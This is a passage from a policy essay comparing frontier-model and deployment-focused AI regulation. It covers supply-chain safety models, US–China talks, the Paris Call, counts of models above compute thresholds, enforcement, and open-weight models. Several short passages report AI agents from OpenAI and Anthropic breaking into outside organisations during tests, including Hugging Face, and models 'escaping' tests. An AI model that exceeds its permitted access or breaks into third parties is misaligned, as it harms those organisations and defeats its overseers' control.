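Laufer and colleagues prove that the effect holds generally for costs of this form. As long as both firms receive some of the revenue, there is always a floor on the specialist alone that lowers safety. There is also always a pair of floors, slightly above what the firms would do anyway, that leaves both with more profit.

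In another version of the model, the firms invest in performance as well as safety. In one example with a developer and three specialists, a floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the developer prevented this.

The amount of safety lost when a floor backfires depends on the developer's share, d. In the worked example, floors between 1 − d/2 and 1 backfire. With a share of 10%, that range is only 0.95 to 1.0, because the developer was contributing just 0.1 before the floor. A developer that charges the triage integrator a small fee per request is probably closer to this case than to an equal split.

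Bargaining divides the loss between the firms but does not remove it. If two equally powerful firms negotiated after learning of the 0.95 floor, the developer's share would fall from 50% to about 26%. Each firm would earn about 0.50, and safety would still be 0.95.

A minimum standard for integrators backfires only if it is slightly below the level the market would have reached without it. A cautious regulator who bases the rule on existing good practice could easily set it there.

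### Where the assumptions fail

The game treats safety as a single number, so the specialist's work can replace the developer's. This is reasonable for some risks, such as the triage assistant missing heart attacks, which the developer could reduce by training on better cases and the integrator by correcting the guidelines. But a hospital rule would never require the integrator to stop the AI model from helping someone make a pathogen, so the developer could not use the integrator's compliance as an excuse to skip that work. The game is therefore of little use for understanding the dangers that frontier laws target.

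Even if both firms can reduce a risk, one may find it much harder. Suppose safety work costs the specialist four times as much as the developer (c₁ = 4). Without regulation, the safety level is then 0.625, of which the developer contributes 0.5. With a floor of 0.6 on the specialist, the developer can cut its contribution only to about 0.21, because the specialist would quit if it had to do more. Safety still falls below the unregulated level.

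Laufer and colleagues also assume penalties so strict that everyone complies. If enforcement is weak, the result can be much worse. In the worked example with the 0.95 floor, the specialist would earn 0.25 by ignoring the rule and 0.05 by following it. If the developer stopped work because it expected the specialist to comply, but the specialist added only its usual 0.5, safety would be half what it was with no law. The developer would stop work if it thought the specialist was more than about 56% likely to comply.

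In the game, revenue also rises with safety, so customers must be able to recognise a safer product and be willing to pay for it. A hospital may notice bad triage advice, but it won't pay extra for a model that refuses to help a terrorist. If safety earns nothing, the developer does no voluntary safety work that a rule on somebody else could displace, so the rule can't backfire in this way. But the firms no longer gain from floors on both of them. They only pay for the public's safety, so a legislature should expect them to resist.

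### A model in which rules do not backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a more detailed model and gets a different result. In it, one developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Each accident costs the firm that used the AI model. More safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

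Requiring a minimum safety level from either the developer or its customers raises safety in this market. Competition generally pushes the customers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Strict rules reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

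Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the developer does its safety work before it negotiates the fee, so a less safe model sells for less. In the earlier game, the firms agree on the share first, and a developer that then stops work still keeps its share.

Real contracts could resemble either model. An integrator that pays by use and can switch to another developer's model next month has some power to punish a careless developer, while one that has signed a long revenue-sharing deal has much less. Since many integrators do pay by use, backfiring is probably less common than the theorem alone would suggest. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, so its result can't be applied to catastrophes.

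One firm's effort can also raise the other firm's costs. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) notes that when an integrator fine-tunes a model with more of its own data, the developer has to supply more computing. A rule that required integrators to do extra safety training on the model would therefore raise the developer's costs too, unless the developer charged for the computing.

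In both models, a developer may do too little if it doesn't bear the consequences. Economists who study accident law reached a similar conclusion long before language models existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the work of Steven Shavell, who argued that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can reduce it, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that party to do too little. In the paper's example, which is close to the triage case, the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the document-retrieval software that caused the error is not.

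Duties can still differ between firms. To reduce missed heart attacks, the developer could test its model on unusual symptoms, and the integrator could test the finished assistant. A firm should not have to guarantee what happens past its accountability horizon, because it can't see that far.

### Agreement between the United States and China

A government that regulates frontier models has only a few developers to supervise, but the leading ones are mostly in two rival countries, the United States and China. If the United States slowed its developers and China did not, American developers would fall behind and the dangerous capability might still be developed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for companies, each of which can slow its own work but not its competitors'.

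Rules for deployed systems mostly work even if no other country adopts them. A Dutch rule for triage assistants, for example, still protects Dutch patients. But the Netherlands can't use regulation to keep out a pathogen that someone made abroad with the help of a foreign model.

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, though they want different things. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he urged AI safeguards while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

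After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

None of these agreements limits what either country's developers may train. The military agreement governs use, and neither side can easily check whether the other follows it. The incident channel could help if an American laboratory's agents broke into a Chinese company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. A quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack.

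Governments do not always need to trust each other to agree on a common position. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's missile sites. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and copying a model's weights takes much less effort than building a missile.

### The Paris Call and who did not sign it

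Other governments have tried to agree on a common position without waiting for the two rivals. In September, more than 20 leaders asked for mandatory safety tests, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed body to oversee frontier models, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a more detailed declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Its premise is that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

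The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That last promise addresses a gap that the Hugging Face break-in made obvious. The declaration also affirms that everyone in the AI ecosystem, not only developers, is responsible according to their role.

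The number of signatories depends on the date of the list. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names ten companies and six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and says the declaration remains open to others. A later list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It names nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Japan's Sakana AI, which was on the earlier list.

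Who did not sign matters more than exactly how many did. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Neither list includes xAI or any Chinese developer. So the two governments with the most power over frontier developers are missing, and OpenAI and Anthropic are bound only by their own promises. Google stayed out even though Britain, where its DeepMind laboratory has its London headquarters, signed.

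The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and it sets no shared limits on risk. Developers have to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to refuse. Still, publishing results in a standard format could help a small country that can't afford its own tests. Governments might also rely on each other's testing and do less themselves, as the firms do in the game. That would save money if at least one of them tested thoroughly, but it would be dangerous if each assumed that another had.

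### Access to a market

A government that can't get a treaty can still set conditions for selling in its territory. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, they will bind a foreign firm that sells a triage assistant to a European hospital, even if the firm's own government objects. The EU uses the same power over general-purpose models, but a developer can keep its newest model out of Europe and still train and use it elsewhere.

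This power depends on the size of the market. Suppose it would cost an integrator $400,000 to adapt its assistant to one small country's rules, and that country's hospitals would pay only $300,000 for the assistant. The integrator would not sell there, and patients would get neither the assistant nor the protection of the rules. A small country might do better to accept products that already meet the EU's rules.

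National rules can also place different demands on the same product. European hospitals will have to follow the supplier's instructions about the low-confidence warnings, while South Korea's AI law generally places no such duty on a hospital. The integrator would have to decide whether to prevent Korean hospitals from turning the warnings off, which might lose it customers who find them distracting. Some differences, such as China's rules on political content, reflect real disagreements that no technical standard will remove. Others, such as different deadlines and forms, are accidents of drafting that governments could fix without giving up anything important.

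Banking regulation offers a possible compromise. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that supervision remains largely national, but authorities from 28 jurisdictions write common standards through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The United States and China both belong to it. Members of an AI equivalent could agree on how to run and report a dangerous-capability test even if they disagreed about which models to restrict.

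### Several centres of control

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that if no single government can control frontier AI, several institutions might each control part of it. They draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on "polycentric" governance, in which partly independent centres watch one another. A laboratory can publish the name of the person with the power to stop a training run. A legislature can attach conditions to a defence budget, an investor can withhold money, and a hospital can refuse to buy a model if the developer won't explain who checked it.

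Hospitals and investors could each act without a treaty. If enough of them set the same condition, developers would have to meet it wherever they were based. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this a race to the top, because customers would prefer products whose safety they could defend to patients or regulators. They admit that this isn't automatic, since if buyers don't ask for outside control, the first developer to accept it takes on a burden and gets nothing in return.

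Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow an idea from treaties for commitments that would slow a developer down. The duty to halt training or a release would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so the first to sign would not fall behind alone. This is a good answer to the problem of going first, but it does not cover laboratories that never sign. A signatory could also withdraw or move its work to a country where the contract did not apply. The researchers therefore think the most powerful systems will eventually need laws with licences and sanctions. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if such reviews become common.

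Having several centres makes it less likely that one captured or careless regulator will leave everyone exposed, but it doesn't ensure that they all push towards safety. The Pentagon used its power as a buyer to remove a supplier's restrictions, and investors who have paid for rapid growth may press a laboratory to go faster. The centres can also leave the work to each other. A hospital may assume that the government tested the model, while the government assumes that the hospital will test the assistant. To prevent this, each centre needs to be clearly responsible for at least one check.

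## How many actors each approach must supervise, and whether it can be enforced

Assigning a check to an institution achieves little if it lacks the staff to carry it out. Supporters of frontier rules often argue that their regulator would supervise only a few companies, while a regulator of deployed systems might supervise tens of thousands. The available counts mostly support this. But the number of models above the legal thresholds is growing quickly, and a short list of companies is less useful once one of them publishes a model's weights.

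### Counting frontier models

Nobody outside the companies has an exact count, because many developers don't publish their training compute. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and 22 more that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. Only two of the 33 had numerical estimates above 10²⁶, the threshold that California and New York use: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The list is now well over a year old, so the numbers must be higher today.

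Only 12 developers made the 33 models on the list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

Compute is easy to check only for a regulator that can demand the developer's own records, because outside estimates are rough. When a developer gives too little information, Epoch AI infers the figure from the model's test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, used 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold, but Epoch's method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Epoch warns that the most speculative figures in its wider database could be 30 times too high or too low.

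### Fixed and relative thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. A fixed threshold stays at a number such as 10²⁵. A relative threshold moves with the largest training run so far, for example by covering any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets:

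| Year | All models so far above 10²⁵ | All models so far above 10²⁶ | New models that year with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns are running totals and the last counts a single year, which exaggerates the contrast. Subtracting one year's median from the next gives a fairer comparison. About 48 new models would pass 10²⁵ in 2028, while about 15 would pass the relative threshold.

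Fixed and relative thresholds diverge because training runs keep growing. Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so a relative threshold of a tenth of the largest run would be 4.6 × 10²⁵. If the largest run grew fourfold each year, it would reach 7.4 × 10²⁷ after two years, and the relative threshold would rise to 7.4 × 10²⁶. A developer that then trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed both fixed thresholds but not the relative one.

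The forecast is flat partly because of the method. Kumar and Manning project the total computing available for AI, assign a share of it to training models for release, and divide that share between large and small models using the proportions from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute. If the total and the largest run both grow fourfold, the same number of runs fits within a factor of ten of the largest. The actual number varied considerably, from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023.

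Kumar and Manning report that their ranges contain the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the model to data that included those years, which makes this a weaker test than it sounds.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the source of the earlier figure of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027, used a different method, but its estimate is close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Its cautious scenario gave about 10 models and its aggressive one about 80. For 2030, the same scenarios give 61 and 528, so a legislator can be confident that the number will grow, but not by how much. Epoch's forecast and Kumar and Manning's both rely on Epoch's database, which includes only notable models, and Epoch warns that the full count could be several times higher for thresholds far below the frontier.

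A relative threshold would keep a regulator's workload steady, but like any cutting-edge definition, it would stop covering older dangerous models. It also creates uncertainty for developers, who may not know how large a rival's latest training run was. Kumar and Manning suggest that the regulator could fix the reference model for three months at a time. To manage the workload under fixed thresholds, they say a regulator could either hire more officials and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models altogether.

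The number of companies probably matters more than the number of models. OpenAI made eight of the 33 models on Epoch's list, but an inspector who had studied its security and its safety framework once would not have to start again for each model. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers".

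### Counting deployments

Estimates for deployed systems are much vaguer. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, but it had no reliable count of AI systems to apply those percentages to. The EU's database of high-risk systems will eventually provide a count of those systems, but the delay to the high-risk rules has postponed that count.

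The EU's statistical office found that 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, or roughly 200,000 firms. If one in ten of them used it for a high-risk purpose, regulators would have about 20,000 deployers to supervise, before counting schools, hospitals and government offices. The AI supply chain map described earlier includes 4,520 organisations and omits most customers of this kind.

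China has an actual count because public services must file before they launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and another 105 apps had completed the shorter local registration. The total has certainly risen since, but it is still closer to the number of frontier models than to 20,000, mainly because China's filing rule does not cover tools that organisations use internally.

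Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough review of a frontier model takes one person half a year and a basic check of a high-risk deployment takes one day. Reviewing the 48 new models forecast for 2028 would then take 24 people. Checking 20,000 deployments once a year would take about 90 inspectors, or three or four for each EU country. Inspecting deployments is therefore more feasible than their number makes it seem, but a one-day check would probably find warnings that had been switched off and miss a subtle bias in hiring.

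Specialist regulators can also review large numbers of systems one at a time. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, the FDA had authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled medical devices by 2025, mostly through a procedure that compares a new device with one already on sale. The FDA already had the staff and legal power to do this, whereas a regulator of tenant screening would have to start without either.

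### Enforcement in New York and Brussels

New York City's hiring law is the best-documented attempt to enforce a rule on many deployers, and its record is poor. The 5% figure given earlier comes from a check of 391 employers, of which only 18 had posted a bias audit. Because the law lets each employer judge whether its own tool is covered, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

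In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department received two complaints in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. Complaints are a bad way to find violations that applicants rarely notice. The auditors' results suggest the city could have found many more violations with its existing powers.

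The EU's AI Office has moved faster against model providers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the office. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models, so these firms can now report a model's faults to the office as well as to the developer.

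Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many had published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none at all. Compliance was patchy here too, but the Commission could write to the companies that had fallen short, whereas New York would have needed to write to thousands of employers just to learn which ones used a tool.

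A company that ignores such a request faces a second one and then a fine. On 11 September, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By mid-October the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute that it does. The doubt probably comes from the Act's exclusion for research and testing, described earlier. The Commission's work is easier because it has only two companies to investigate, but its case could still fail if the Act does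 not cover these models.

Staffing is also a concern in Brussels, where the AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, some of whom work on promoting AI. In the package that delayed the high-risk rules, the European Commission also proposed putting the office in charge of systems built on general-purpose models. That would avoid splitting responsibility for a product between Brussels and 27 national authorities, but depending on the final scope, it could add many deployments to an office designed to supervise a few model providers. Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities.

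### What compliance costs

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment is still the main official estimate of costs for deployed systems. It estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's price. A deployer might also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. For 20,000 systems, suppliers' costs would total €180 million to €290 million.

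These averages hide a large fixed cost. The study behind the assessment estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A medical-device maker already has one, but the small firm that built the triage assistant might not, and setting one up could cost it more than all its other compliance work.

The companies that frontier laws cover can more easily afford the paperwork, as the earlier example of a developer spending $2 billion a year showed. The larger cost would come from delay, if officials had the power to block releases and held back a model that was ready to sell. That cost could be very high, depending on how long the delay lasted and what competitors did in the meantime. An estimate that counts only staff hours and auditors' fees would leave it out.

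### How far the rules reach an agent's actions

Enforcement also depends on whether a rule covers the step that went wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* divides an AI system into eight layers, from its source data to the actions it takes, and scores six sets of rules on each. Four are laws: the EU AI Act, India's data protection law, China's AI rules, and US federal and state law. The other two are voluntary standards, one from the US agency NIST and one from the International Organization for Standardization.

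A score of 0 means no provision reaches the layer, and a 1 means the rules reach it only indirectly or through voluntary guidance. A 2 means a general duty covers it, and a 3 means a specific, enforceable duty is aimed at it. The book presents the scores as its authors' own reading of the texts and gives a reason for each, so readers who disagree can change a score and recompute the averages.

There is good reason to change some. The NIST framework scores 3 for the model and for output although it is entirely voluntary, so on the book's own scale it should not get more than 1. The last column below applies that limit to both voluntary standards:

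| Layer | Average score | Average with voluntary standards limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Retrieved information | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Model | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Output | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Memory | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Agent's reasoning and delegation | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Actions | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Feedback and monitoring | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The gap between models and actions shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.0. None of the four laws scores above 0 for the agent layer.

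The book's running example is an invented system that reads chest X-rays at a clinic in India and is allowed to order follow-up tests without asking a doctor. If the system booked a test for a patient whose file says she has declined further testing, the company could still have complied with every rule that applied to it. None of those rules would have prevented the mistake or even led to a record of it.

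The averages do not show that frontier laws work better than laws on deployed systems. Much of the EU's top score for models comes from duties on high-risk systems, and those duties are not yet in force. The scores also measure what the texts cover, so they would be the same if nobody enforced the laws. And they leave out most industry-specific rules, which according to the book go further in health, finance and legal practice. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, for example, strictly limits what the app can prescribe. General AI laws contain few such limits, and their absence matters more as companies give agents more authority.

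### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are hard to regulate under either approach. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see who uses them, correct the copies or switch them off. A licence can forbid misuse, but a criminal will ignore it, and the developer may never find out.

One organisation controls the model only until it publishes the weights, so a regulator that wants testing or stronger safeguards has to require them before then. The preamble to the EU AI Act, in the copy that DATUREX publishes, gives this as a reason for developers to notify the AI Office early if they plan an open release. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk. The Commission's threat of a recall would be much less effective for a model whose weights are public, because the Commission could order European hosting companies to remove the files but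 could not delete copies from a hacker's laptop.

This approach requires authority over the developer, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A US law that kept every American developer from publishing weights would not have prevented its release.

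According to reports in July 2026, US officials were considering using Chinese open models as a reference level for deciding which American models to release. Blocking an American model adds little safety if anyone can already download an equally capable Chinese one. But this approach would let Chinese developers influence American release policy. Suppose an American model scores 75 on a hacking test and the best Chinese open model scores 60, so officials hold the American model back. Six months later a Chinese company publishes a model that scores 75, and officials allow the American model's release. The American model is as dangerous as before, and defenders now face two such models. Two models with the same score may also have different strengths, so the second could help attackers with something the first did badly.

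One argument for controls at the point of harm is that some capable models are already public and will stay so. Controls such as DNA screening work whichever model an attacker uses. Rules for deployers also work quite well with open-weight models when the deployer obeys the law. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers is as easy to inspect as one that rents access, and perhaps easier, because nobody can change the model without the hospital's knowledge. Regulators can also identify and locate an integrator that builds a product on such a model, and its customers can sue it.

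Neither approach can supervise someone who runs a model privately and intends harm. Police can act only after the crime, and checks by cloud companies miss anyone who owns suitable hardware. Protection against these users depends on what developers did before release and how well the potential targets have prepared.

Those targets have some warning because open models lag behind closed ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra by 10 September 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one with similar hacking abilities would appear in about March or April 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards it had. A hospital with out-of-date software would do better to prepare for that date than to rely on the federal bills, which could not have much effect by then, or the EU's high-risk rules, which apply well after it.
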